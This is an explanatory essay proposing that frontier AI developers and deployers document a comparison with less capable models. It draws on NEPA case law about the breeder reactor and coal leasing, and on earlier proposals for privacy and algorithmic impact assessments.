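# Requiring Documented Consideration of Less Capable Models Before Deploying Frontier AI

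## What a duty to consider alternatives is, and how it reached AI

A duty to consider alternatives is a legal rule that requires a decision-maker to compare a proposal, in writing, with other ways of reaching the same goal before going ahead. US environmental law has contained one since 1970. Suppose a state benefits office wants to use a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, to read disability claims and recommend which ones to approve. Under a similar rule for AI, the office would have to explain in writing, before signing the contract, why a weaker system would not do. Last year's model may read medical files nearly as well. A small program that only checks whether a file is complete might clear most of the backlog and leave the recommendations to caseworkers. The office may have good reasons to reject both alternatives,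 but it would have to record them where other people can check them.

The reason to consider a less capable model is that extra capability can bring extra risk. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the label "AI" covers everything from a small teaching model to an autonomous agent that uses tools, and that the worst harm these systems can do differs by orders of magnitude. If a weaker system would do the job just as well, the public takes on the additional risk without any benefit.

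### How the environmental rule works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, directly binds only federal agencies. Mandelker (2010) explains in *The National Environmental Policy Act* that it also affects companies and state governments when their projects have a federal link. Examples include a mine that needs a federal permit, a state highway that takes federal money, and a pipeline that crosses federal land. A federal agency must then study the environmental effects before approving the project. The agency often lets the company seeking the permit draft the study, but must defend it in court as its own.

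Most projects reviewed under NEPA never get the full study. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) describes how agencies decide which ones do. The agency first checks whether the project belongs to a class it has already exempted as harmless. If not, it writes a short environmental assessment, which estimates the project's effects and surveys alternatives. The agency must write an environmental impact statement (EIS), the long report for which NEPA is best known, only if the effects look significant. Perhaps one assessment in a hundred leads to an EIS, partly because developers promise to reduce the damage so that the agency can find it insignificant. Critics see this as a way of evading the law, while admirers say the law is working, since developers are designing harm out of their projects to avoid the paperwork. Froomkin could not determine which side is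 right, because agencies rarely go back to check whether anyone carried out the promised measures or whether they worked.

The statute lists five things that an EIS must cover:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- the adverse effects that nobody can avoid if it goes ahead
- alternatives to it
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
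- any irreversible commitment of resources

The statute mentions alternatives only briefly. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the detailed regulations in 1978, gave them much more weight and called the alternatives section the "heart" of the statement. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) reproduces the regulation as it stood that year, before Congress rewrote the statute's wording on alternatives in 2023. Agencies had to "rigorously explore and objectively evaluate all reasonable alternatives" and briefly explain why they dropped any early. They had to describe the remaining options in enough detail for a reviewer to compare their merits. Those options had to include any reasonable ones outside the agency's jurisdiction, as well as the no-action alternative, the baseline in which the project does not happen.

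The drafters had good reason to emphasize alternatives, because a reader can learn little from a list of harms alone. A highway through a wetland is harder to justify if a route two miles north would carry the same traffic. The duty covers only reasonable alternatives. A federal appeals court held in 1972 that it does not require a "crystal ball" inquiry, and agencies judge what is reasonable against the project's stated purpose.

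Opponents who think a statement is inadequate can sue. NEPA carries no fines or criminal penalties, but if the opponents win, the court orders the agency to redo its analysis, which usually delays the project for a long time. The judge reviews the agency's work under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Under this standard, the judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant information and gave reasons that fit it. An agency can lose if it ignored an obvious alternative or rejected one on grounds that its own data contradict. An agency that studied the alternatives honestly will generally win, even if it then picked the most damaging one.

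The Supreme Court settled that last point in two cases that Selbst recounts. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), an appeals court had given environmental considerations decisive weight in a dispute over low-income housing in Manhattan. The Supreme Court reversed and called NEPA's duties "essentially procedural". In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a ski resort on national forest land, the Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

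### Procedural and substantive duties

A procedural duty requires someone to study a decision and explain it, but leaves them free to choose. For example, a town might require its clerk to collect three quotes before buying a photocopier and to write a note explaining her choice, but she could still buy the most expensive machine.

A substantive duty limits the choice itself. If the same town told the clerk to buy the cheapest copier that prints forty pages a minute, she would have to buy that one, and her reasons for preferring another would hardly matter.

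A procedural rule would require the benefits office to write the comparison, but would then let it buy whichever system it preferred. A substantive rule would forbid the frontier model whenever a weaker system reached an adequacy threshold, the minimum performance that counts as doing the job. A speed threshold, such as forty pages a minute, is easy to set, but it is much harder to decide how many wrongly refused disability claims are acceptable. A substantive rule cannot operate until someone decides this. A procedural rule can start without an agreed answer, though the office would still need some working standard of its own to say that the weaker system fell short.

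Mandelker reports that researchers have studied NEPA's influence on agency decisions many times, and that most found a moderately positive effect. The effect is weaker than the law's admirers would like, but it suggests that a purely procedural duty can change what agencies do rather than only add paperwork. The threat of delay and the prospect of having to defend a poor choice in public probably both contribute to the effect.

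### What counts as a less capable alternative

In environmental law, the alternatives are other routes, other sites and smaller projects. An AI system can be scaled back in more than one way. Toh and Jain distinguish two decisions that people often conflate: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. A developer could limit capability by deploying a smaller model, or limit access by offering a frontier model only to vetted customers. Either would be less risky than selling the full model to everyone.

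Who is choosing also matters, because developers and deployers have only some options in common. The developer trains and releases a model, and the deployer, here the benefits office, puts it to a particular use.

| Alternative | What a developer can do | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older general model | Release the smaller model and hold back the larger one, or keep an older one on sale | Choose it, as long as someone still offers it |
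| Narrow model | Train a model for one kind of task | Buy one, or train one on its own data |
| Same model, abilities blocked | Leave dangerous material out of training, train the model to refuse, filter requests | Switch off web access and other tools, require human sign-off before any action |
| Same model, access limited | Host the model instead of publishing it, and serve only vetted customers | Limit which staff may use it, and for which cases |
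| No AI | Withhold the release | Leave the work to people or to ordinary software |

Some of these options are harder for outsiders to undo than others. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Toh and Jain point out that a developer loses these controls over any copy of the model's weights that someone downloads. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. So for a developer planning to publish its weights, a version of the same model trained to refuse dangerous requests is a poor alternative to the full model, since outsiders can cheaply remove that training. A smaller model is a better alternative, because nobody can give it frontier ability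 for a few hundred dollars.

Deployers, by contrast, can choose only from what developers sell, so they cannot pick last year's model if its developer has retired it. The benefits office might therefore honestly record that the best alternative is no longer available, which would reflect the developer's choices more than the office's.

### From pollution to surveillance

The impact statement moved into computing through privacy law. Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued that mass surveillance resembles pollution because it benefits the people who collect the data but harms everyone they watch. He proposed "Privacy Impact Notices", modelled on the environmental impact statement, that public bodies and private firms would have to produce before starting any large project with a significant effect on privacy.

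Alternatives appear in Froomkin's proposal mainly as a ground for going to court. Federal agencies already had to write privacy assessments for their computer systems and identify alternatives. But outsiders could not enforce these requirements, and some of the assessments were poor. Froomkin proposed letting the public challenge a project if the agency had inadequately addressed the privacy consequences or "the feasible alternatives". He expected the prospect of a challenge to push organizations to build in privacy protections or look for other ways to achieve the same end.

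In a footnote, Froomkin also gave some examples that come close to the idea of a less capable system. A street sensor that measures only decibels is better for privacy than one that records conversations, and images with blurred faces may be better than whole images. He acknowledged that collectors dislike such options because a degraded sensor may defeat the purpose of the project and rules out uses that nobody has thought of yet. Buyers of frontier models could make the same two complaints about a weaker model, but the second deserves some suspicion because nobody has assessed those unknown uses.

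NEPA reaches private companies through permits, and Froomkin noted that private data collection needed none. He concluded that covering private firms fully would take new legislation. Anyone who wanted an alternatives duty for AI developers would likewise have to specify which event triggers it.

### From surveillance to algorithms

Two years later, Selbst applied the model to predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Police departments were buying these tools without knowing how well they worked or whom they harmed. He proposed requiring departments to first publish an "algorithmic impact statement". Of the three early proposals, his covers alternatives in by far the most detail, because he went through the NEPA regulation clause by clause and found that five of its six requirements carried over directly.

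The department would have to explain its design choices, measure how well each system and configuration performed using the best available audit methods, and measure the discriminatory effect of each. It would not have to explain why the results differed, which Selbst thought might be impossible for some software. This is useful for frontier models, whose inner workings are even harder to explain, because measured results can be compared without explaining the mechanism behind them. Selbst conceded that the number of possible alternative algorithms is practically infinite. Professionals would have to judge which were reasonable, and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage them from examining too few.

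He gave particular weight to the no-action alternative. He thought police, like most institutions, look more readily for reasons to adopt new technology than for reasons to decline it, and vendors often sell these systems as a way to save money. So the department would have to ask whether the software would do better or worse than existing practice, which might itself be discriminatory. It would have to ask this early, because once a department has spent the money, it considers how to proceed rather than whether to, and the person who signed the contract is probably helping to write the statement.

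Selbst regarded NEPA's lack of substantive force as a weakness, and suggested that a statute could go further by letting judges take a "hard look" at the choice itself, with some balancing of costs and benefits. He acknowledged that judges would need a standard for how much discrimination is too much, and that people disagree about what it should be. Even with such review, he described his scheme as primarily procedural and accepted that it would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate.

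The next proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), kept little of this. Published by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, it drew on the EIS and cited Selbst. A public agency would disclose each automated decision system it used or planned to use, assess the system's effects on fairness and bias, take public comments, give outside researchers access and answer challenges. This process would begin before the agency committed itself to a system. The framework would cover donated software as well as purchases. The data company Palantir, for example, had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, and the city council was largely unaware of it as a result.

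But the framework does not require an agency to compare the proposed system with another one. Its closest provisions are the question of where, or if, a system's use is acceptable and the requirement that the agency explain why the system will have a net positive impact on the communities concerned. An agency could address both thoroughly for one product without considering any other.

Other writers on AI borrowed just as selectively, and the comparison with alternatives largely dropped out. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for standard declarations by suppliers of AI services, described the EIS as a document about effects on species, air, water and local communities. It left out the alternatives section, which the environmental regulations called the heart of the EIS. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a later study of impact assessments across several fields, identified ten components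 that all of them share. The ten include public consultation and redress for harm, but not a comparison with alternatives.

### Frontier models

A brief search found no published proposal for developers or deployers to compare a frontier model with less capable ones before releasing or using it, though one may exist. On present evidence, the idea extends work by Froomkin, Selbst and AI Now by comparing alternatives on capability instead of intrusiveness or discrimination.

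The most similar proposal comes from engineering. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) propose that an organization first fix its functional requirement, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that is sufficient, with a verified margin. They attribute the over-specified systems now in use to skipping the first step. Their reasons are mostly cost, energy and scarce computing power, although they add that smaller and narrower systems are often easier to govern. The proposal is closer in form to the clerk's second instruction, to buy the cheapest copier that meets the specification, than to the first.

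Toh and Jain would give only vetted organizations access to the most capable systems, and legitimate need would be one of the tests. Needing a top-tier system implies that a weaker one would not be enough. However, their scheme sorts systems into tiers, and its criteria for doing so do not include a written comparison.

Existing rules for frontier developers mostly don't require them to consider alternatives. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain why they are proceeding with deployment, and developers have become interested in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case can succeed without mentioning any other system. The benefits office's frontier model might pass even though last year's model would handle the same claims with less capacity for harm.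 The frontier model could also be safer than every alternative and still fail, if none of the available systems was safe enough to decide who gets a disability payment.

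## The breeder reactor program and its rival technologies

A developer commits to training a larger model before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do. In the early 1970s, American courts considered whether NEPA applied to a similar decision by the federal government, which was spending heavily on a new type of nuclear reactor although no commercial plant existed.

The liquid-metal fast breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. A breeder converts the far more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors but can also be used in nuclear weapons. Supporters expected uranium to become scarce and expensive, which would make breeders very valuable.

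The Atomic Energy Commission had encouraged breeder research for more than 20 years. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), Congress was giving the program about $100 million a year. Total spending would reach about $2 billion by 1980, as much as the government spent on developing all other energy sources combined. The Commission expected breeders to produce a quarter of the country's electricity by 2000. By then they would also have produced 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

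The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that collected and published information on scientific issues, sued the Commission in May 1971. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Challenging the environmental impact of a major long-range agency program* (1971), it asked only for an impact statement that assessed alternatives to the program as a whole, and did not ask the court to stop the program. Separate statements on each test facility would not have served the same purpose, because a statement on one test reactor can compare sites and cooling systems but is poorly suited to considering whether the country should be developing solar power instead.

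The Commission replied that it was too early to write the "detailed statement" that NEPA required, because the effects of commercial breeders were still remote and hypothetical and it did not have enough information. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed, holding that the Commission owed a statement only when it built a demonstration plant and could consider alternatives then. The Environmental Law Reporter conceded that the Commission's argument had some merit. Courts had been strict about thoroughness, so an agency that wrote a statement about a reactor that did not yet exist might well lose in court because the statement was vague.

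### When a study is due

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the decision in 1973. Judge J. Skelly Wright accepted that an early statement would be less detailed than a later one. The Commission had to provide only as much detail as current knowledge allowed, but it also had to point out what it did not know and fill the gaps as the program went on. It could not use the difficulty of forecasting as a reason to skip the study.

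Wright's main reason for not waiting was that once technologies are commercially feasible, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". By the time a demonstration plant was running, many people would have a financial interest in building more. The Commission also admitted that breeder funding was drawing money away from research on other promising energy sources, so those sources would be further behind by the time anyone compared them.

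He called the timing of the statement the most difficult question in the case, and gave four factors for deciding it:

- how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon
- how much meaningful information exists about its effects, and about alternatives and their effects
- how far the agency is making commitments it cannot reverse and closing off other options
- how severe the environmental effects will be if the technology succeeds

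The court found that all four called for a statement immediately. The Commission could hardly claim that the effects were remote, since it hoped to have a workable reactor and a commercial framework by 1980.

In most programs the factors will conflict, because waiting improves the information but removes options. The court therefore asked for a broad statement early and a more specific one for each later project. It also suggested that agencies regularly review whether it was time for a statement, and required them to give written reasons whenever they decided not to prepare one.

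The factors apply differently at each stage of a frontier model's development. Before training, a commercial product is likely and may be only months away, but the developer can estimate the model's abilities only from smaller models. The developer's options are still open, so this is the best time to ask whether a narrower model would do. During internal use, the developer can test the new model against its predecessors, but the model may already be able to cause harm, for instance if it has access to the company's systems or if someone steals the weights. By the time of release, the developer has its best information, but it has spent the training money and will want a return. If it publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model later.

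This suggests writing a short record of alternatives before a large training run, then revising it before internal use and again before release. Most small models would need no record under the severity factor.

A law would also have to specify who could enforce the duty, since nobody can show an injury from a model that does not exist yet. The same problem arose in the breeder case, where the court let the Institute sue because the lack of a statement hampered its work of informing the public.

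The four factors did not last long as a legal test. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1975), the D.C. Circuit applied them to coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, where the Interior Department had commissioned regional studies but had not proposed a regional plan. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Powell wrote that NEPA contains no balancing test, that an agency needs a final statement only when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and that courts could not order it to start earlier. He also objected on practical grounds that without a plan, nobody could predict how much mining would occur, so there was nothing definite to compare with anything else.

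Justice Marshall disagreed with this part of the ruling. He argued that if courts can step in only after an agency has made its basic decision, the agency will be tempted to write a statement that justifies that decision. He would have let courts act sooner in a narrow class of cases, where the agency was likely to go ahead and the danger of having no statement was great.

Some programs still needed program statements after *Kleppe*. The government conceded that its new national coal-leasing program needed one, and the Court agreed. Mandelker reports that later courts have required them for formal programs, but that one court did not require one for a study of whether a waterway needed more locks. The breeder program had its own budget and target dates, so it was probably closer to a formal program than to a study. Wright's decision to require a statement for it might therefore have stood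 under *Kleppe*, even though the Court rejected his test.

An AI statute could avoid this uncertainty by specifying its trigger, such as the start of a training run above a certain size. Powell's practical objection would be weaker for training runs than it was for coal, because a planned run has a budget, a start date and usually a purpose. But a trigger based on size would miss some cases, such as when a developer makes an existing model much more dangerous by giving it new tools.

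### Which alternatives count

An agency also has to know how widely to look for alternatives. The D.C. Circuit addressed this a year before the breeder ruling, in Judge Leventhal's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (1972). The Interior Department wanted to sell oil and gas leases on almost 380,000 acres of seabed off Louisiana, next to the country's greatest complex of coastal marshes. In its impact statement, the department was frank about oil spills and damage to the marsh. A witness for the Audubon Society complained that the draft approved the sale even though its contents seemed to support the opposite conclusion.

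The Department was much less thorough about alternatives. It listed eight other ways to obtain energy, but treated their environmental effects as beyond the scope of the statement. One alternative was to end the quotas on imported oil. The government argued that the Department did not have to study this option because it had no power over the quotas.

Leventhal rejected that argument. The lease sale was part of a national energy plan, and the statement would go to the President and Congress, who could change the quotas. The Department therefore had to describe the environmental effects of changing them. It also could not ignore an option just because it would supply only part of the energy, since a partial substitute might allow a smaller sale.

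For the benefits office, the program that only checks whether files are complete would count as a partial alternative, because it might leave far fewer claims for a frontier model to handle. The office might also have to discuss last year's model even if its developer had retired it, at least if the record went to state officials who could negotiate to bring it back.

Leventhal limited the duty with what he called a "rule of reason". The sale was meant to relieve a shortage expected in the mid-1970s, so the Department did not have to say more about oil shale or geothermal energy, which were unlikely to contribute much before 1980. Nor did it have to study options so remote that they depended on, for example, repealing the antitrust laws. Judge MacKinnon, who dissented in part, thought that ending the import quotas was unrealistic too. He argued that if foreign oil replaced offshore production,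 the country would be unable to resist high prices or defend itself in an emergency, and that Congress had already decided in 1953 that it urgently needed offshore oil. The judges disagreed on whether an agency could treat existing national policy as fixed.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) narrowed the duty further. The dispute over alternatives concerned a nuclear plant at Midland, Michigan, not the Vermont Yankee plant. In 1969, Consumers Power had applied for a permit to build the Midland plant. The impact statement compared nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, but the D.C. Circuit (1976) noted that it did not consider any way to reduce demand. If customers used less electricity, the region might not need the plant. A local group that the courts called Saginaw had raised energy conservation in its comments, and the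 licensing board had replied that the subject was "beyond our province".

The Commission later accepted that conservation could be relevant, but said objectors first had to make reasonably specific proposals and offer some evidence for them. The appeals court found this arbitrary. It said that once a comment had drawn enough attention to an alternative, the Commission had to investigate it enough to judge whether it deserved a full study.

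The Supreme Court sided with the Commission. It held that alternatives "must be bounded by some notion of feasibility" and that an agency does not have to find every conceivable one. "Energy conservation" was too broad to analyze as it stood, since it could cover almost anything that might lower demand. The Court also judged the Commission by what people knew at the time. The final statement predated the oil shortages of 1973, and few officials had taken conservation seriously before then. Saginaw had barely taken part in the proceedings, although the Commission had repeatedly invited it to clarify its position. The ruling rested partly on deference to agencies, which the Court has demanded much more strongly since 2025.

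Expecting objectors to be specific is reasonable when they have the relevant facts. Opponents of the Midland plant could study electricity use and propose ways to reduce it. But someone who suspects that a smaller AI model would be enough may have no access to the developer's unreleased models or test results. If a law for AI copied the *Vermont Yankee* rule unchanged, developers could leave out alternatives that only they knew about. The law could instead require each developer to address its own models even if no one raises them, so that outsiders would have to make the case only for other options.

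The Court's point about hindsight would also matter, because a weaker model that fails a task in March may have a successor that passes by September. A developer should not be at fault for failing to predict this, but it would need to date its record and repeat the comparison before the next major decision.

### What happened to the breeder

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the breeder program passed to the new Energy Research and Development Administration. The agency issued the final program statement in December 1975, about two and a half years after the court's ruling. A frontier AI developer might release several models in that time, so a study that took as long would be useless for AI.

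The program later shrank, and in May 1982 the U.S. Department of Energy supplemented the earlier statement with its *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*. According to the Department's summary, *Liquid-Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program, Supplemental*, the supplement re-examined the program's purpose, need and timing. It also covered other ways of producing electricity, but only those the Department expected to be available in the same period as the breeder.

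That limit resembles Leventhal's reason for excluding oil shale. It makes sense for an urgent shortage, but less for a research program lasting decades, because how soon a technology is ready depends partly on how much the government spends on it. If officials give most of the money to breeders, they can truthfully report that the other technologies will not be ready in time.

Neither statement stopped the program. The political fight was over the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a demonstration plant planned for Tennessee. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, but Congress kept funding it. The American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River in the Spotlight* reproduces a 1977 report that describes Carter's message vetoing an energy authorization bill as centered on objections to the breeder and on nuclear proliferation.

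*The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, lists Carter's reasons for opposing the plant. He was concerned about proliferation, saw less need for commercial breeders, and considered the plant obsolete, too small and too expensive. He did not want to abandon breeders entirely. According to a 1982 GAO report, his administration aimed to keep a strong research program that would study designs less useful to countries seeking weapons. In effect, he was proposing a less dangerous form of the same technology.

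Workers began clearing the site in September 1982. By then, according to an article from that autumn, *Perils of Clinch River*, conservative groups had joined the project's older opponents. Their objections were mainly economic. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) traced the project to 1960s fears that uranium prices would soar in the 1980s, and argued that the economic assumptions behind it had proved badly wrong. *The Clinch River Folly*, also from Heritage, pointed to new uranium discoveries, a slowdown in building nuclear plants and growing cost overruns. Congress ended the project's funding in 1983.

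Cost and proliferation policy explain most of this outcome. A brief search found no historian who credits the impact statement with ending the project, and GAO did not list it among Carter's reasons. The statement may have contributed indirectly by giving opponents material for their arguments, but that is speculation. Some of the project's support had little to do with energy. According to a history from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, President Nixon, its most powerful backer, valued it less as a commercial venture than as a way to win votes through government-funded jobs and show his commitment to big science. A better comparison of energy sources would probably not have changed his mind.

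Congress eventually faced the questions that the Scientists' Institute had raised in 1971. In *The Clinch River Folly*, Heritage urged it to ask how the breeder compared with other technologies competing for research money, and when the country would need a breeder. A program statement should answer these questions, but Congress settled them in a budget fight, after the government had been paying for the project for years.

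## Coal leases and the alternatives analyses courts rejected

An agency can write an alternatives analysis and still lose in court if its reasoning is unsound. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, Colorado and four other states, rejected two such analyses in disputes over coal.

### Coal that other mines would replace

In the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), environmental groups challenged four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal coal, had approved the leases so that two mines could keep operating after they used up their existing reserves. Together the mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal from the new leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly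 6 percent of US emissions in 2008.

The BLM had to compare issuing the leases with the no-action alternative of refusing them. It concluded that national emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the coal if it refused. The court called this the "perfect substitution" assumption. If it is true, refusing the leases does nothing for the climate, just as holding back an AI model does nothing for safety if a rival would release an equally capable one anyway.

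The court found no evidence for the assumption in the agency's record. The BLM had not shown how much coal other mines could produce, how quickly, or at what price. It had even written that the replacement coal would be more expensive, which undermined its own conclusion. Judge Baldock, in a concurring opinion, set out the court's reasoning in four steps:

1. Refusing the leases would remove about a fifth of the nation's annual coal supply.
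2. Replacement coal would cost more.
3. When coal costs more, demand for it falls.
4. Burning less coal has less effect on the climate.

One of the BLM's main sources, a 2008 forecast by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, supported the third step. In the forecast's high-cost scenario, the price of coal in 2030 was 52 percent higher than in the main scenario, and the country used 16 percent less coal. The BLM replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price. But coal use could grow with or without the leases and still be lower without them, and the no-action comparison is meant to measure that difference.

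The court held that the BLM could not assume complete substitution without evidence, and that the assumption was irrational in any case because it contradicted basic supply and demand. It did not say how much substitution would occur or require the agency to use the government's computer model of energy markets. According to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*, the ruling was the first major appeals court decision to address the substitution theory directly.

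The judges ordered the BLM to revise its impact statement and its decisions but did not cancel the leases. Companies were already mining three of the four tracts and had paid the government more than $1.5 billion for them.

In July 2018 the Bureau of Land Management published a draft of its new analysis, the *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment*. It again concluded that refusing the leases would not significantly affect national emissions, but this time it gave reasons. American coal mines had run at about 85 percent of capacity in 2008, so other mines could have produced more. Power plants built for coal cannot easily switch fuels, so demand responds only weakly to price.

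Readers could now check the argument, and parts of it are weak. Unused capacity in 2008 was about 200 million tons, less than the 230 million that the two mines would have stopped producing, although other mines would have had years to expand. In the 2008 forecast, coal use also responded to price, though only weakly, falling by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise. The BLM added that coal production had fallen since it sold the leases, while Wyoming prices had stayed fairly stable. But the two mines had about ten years of coal left in 2008 without the new leases, so refusing to sell those would have had little effect on output before 2018.

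WildEarth Guardians complained that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) still claimed that refusing the leases would make no difference to the climate. The BLM later finalized the analysis and announced in *BLM Wyoming finalizes environmental assessment on Wright Area coal leasing decisions* that it had resolved the deficiencies. The lawsuit had produced a more detailed argument for the same decision, while mining continued. An order to rewrite an alternatives record for AI would have a similarly limited effect if the developer kept selling the model in the meantime.

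### The Pilot Knob option

The second case, the Tenth Circuit's *High Country Conservation v. United States Forest Service* (2020), concerned an option the agency had declined to study. A federal rule bans road construction on about 4.2 million acres of national forest in Colorado. The Forest Service wanted an exception for the North Fork coal area to let companies build temporary roads for exploration and mining. It studied three options in detail. Environmental groups proposed another, which would keep the ban in one of the area's three parts, Pilot Knob, and lift it in the other two.

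| Option | Acres kept roadless | Acres open to mining | Accessible coal (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no exception | 19,700 | 0 | None |
| C: exception that leaves out possible wilderness | 7,100 | 12,600 | 95 |
| Pilot Knob: exception for the other two parts | 4,900 | 14,800 | 128 |
| B: full exception, which the agency chose | 0 | 19,700 | About 170, inferred from the court's percentages |

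The Forest Service dropped the Pilot Knob option because it would reduce long-term access to coal. Judge Lucero pointed out that this reason would rule out every option except the full exception. The agency had also given the project two purposes, conserving roadless land and keeping coal available, but its explanation dealt only with coal. (An agency can avoid this trap by defining the purpose so narrowly that only one option fits, a tactic that the Gross Dam dispute tested.)

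In court, the agency's lawyers offered better reasons. They said that Pilot Knob contained an idle mine, Elk Creek, that might reopen, and that the option was too similar to Option C to need its own study. The court refused to uphold the decision on either ground because the agency had not raised them when it dropped the option.

The court also disagreed that the two options were similar. The Pilot Knob option would make 35 percent more coal available than Option C and protect about 30 percent less land. The protected land would also be different, and would include winter range for deer and bald eagles that the other two parts lack. The Pilot Knob option would probably interfere less with mining too, because Option C closed land next to a working mine, whereas Elk Creek's operator had auctioned off equipment and demolished some of the site.

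Judge Kelly dissented on this point. He thought the three options already covered a reasonable range, and the agency had considered and dropped 12 others. He also thought the record made the Elk Creek reason clear enough. He worried that opponents could delay projects by proposing ever finer variations.

Selbst had conceded the same difficulty for algorithms. The environmental regulations addressed it by requiring agencies to study a reasonable number of examples "covering the full spectrum" when there are very many possibilities. *Union Neighbors United Inc. v. Jewell* (2020), a law journal article on a different case, quotes this rule. Kelly had a respectable argument that the Forest Service had met this requirement, but the agency's explanation for leaving out Pilot Knob was much harder to defend.

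The remedy was stronger than in the Wyoming case. The appeals court ordered the lower court to cancel the whole exception, although the mining company had asked it to remove only Pilot Knob.

The groups lost on a second alternative, which would have made the company flare, or burn off, methane from its mine. The agencies said they lacked data on the site and that federal mine safety officials had never approved flaring at an active coal mine. The court accepted these reasons, even though the Forest Service had earlier put off studying flaring until the leasing stage and then argued at the leasing stage that it was too early. An AI developer could likewise postpone the comparison with less capable models from training to internal use and then to release. A law could prevent this by requiring any developer that postpones the comparison to name the stage at which it will do so.

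### How courts catch a bad comparison

A missing middle option like Pilot Knob is one of several faults that recur in these cases. Judges can find it by ranking the options by acreage or tonnage and asking why the agency left a gap. If the state benefits office compared its frontier model only with using no AI, the gap would be obvious, because last year's model falls between the two.

Boilerplate is harder to identify because a standard reason may be true. The BLM's four decision records for the Wyoming leases discussed the no-action alternative and climate change in practically identical terms. The court found no facts to support the repeated conclusion. The repetition itself was not the legal error, since the same question arose for each lease. The benefits office would be writing boilerplate if it said only that older models are less accurate. Reporting how many errors each model made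 on the same 500 claims would let a reviewer judge whether the difference mattered.

An agency can also study an option that has little chance of changing the decision. After the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) adopted a land-use plan for the Buffalo area of Wyoming in 2015, a court told it to consider making less coal available. Its revised study, Bureau of Land Management (2019), added a "reduced coal alternative". According to the agency's *BLM releases record of decision and approved amendment for Buffalo Field Office*, it then kept about 495,000 acres available for leasing, about 41,000 more than under the reduced option. That option would therefore have cut the area by only about 8 percent.

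A court can detect this by checking whether the options' results differ enough to offer a real choice, without proving that anyone designed the option to lose. According to American Experiment's *No new coal leases in MT, WY Powder River basin*, another ruling in 2022 required the BLM to consider no-leasing and limited-leasing options. Pagosa Daily Post's *Biden Administration to End Coal Leasing in Powder River Basin* (2024) reported that the BLM chose in May 2024 to end new coal leasing in the basin. A change of president and a weaker coal market probably explain much of that decision, but the new study at least gave officials the option to consider.

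An AI developer could make an alternative look worse than it is by testing it unfairly, for example by giving the new model web access and carefully written instructions and testing the older model without either. The scores alone would not show this, so the record would have to describe how the developer tested each system.

A false baseline is an error in the no-action alternative itself. Highway agencies in North Carolina reported that a proposed toll road, the Monroe Bypass, would reduce traffic compared with not building it. Legal Planet's *40 years hasn't taught some agencies much* (2012) explains that the "no action" figures came from a regional planning model that already included the toll road, so the agencies were in effect comparing the road with itself. When people questioned the result, the agencies adjusted the numbers a little but insisted that the analysis was accurate.

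In *N. Carolina Wildlife v. N. Carolina Dep't Transp* (2012), the Fourth Circuit held that the agencies had broken the law by failing to disclose critical assumptions and giving the public incorrect information. Federal officials withdrew their approval of the road two months later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The traffic result looked odd, but someone had to trace the data to its source to confirm the error. The Fourth Circuit remarked, in a passage vLex reproduces, that courts "not infrequently" find violations when agencies miscalculate this baseline.

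The benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If it measured its caseworkers' accuracy during a trial in which they could see the frontier model's recommendations, the figures would not measure how well caseworkers do without AI.

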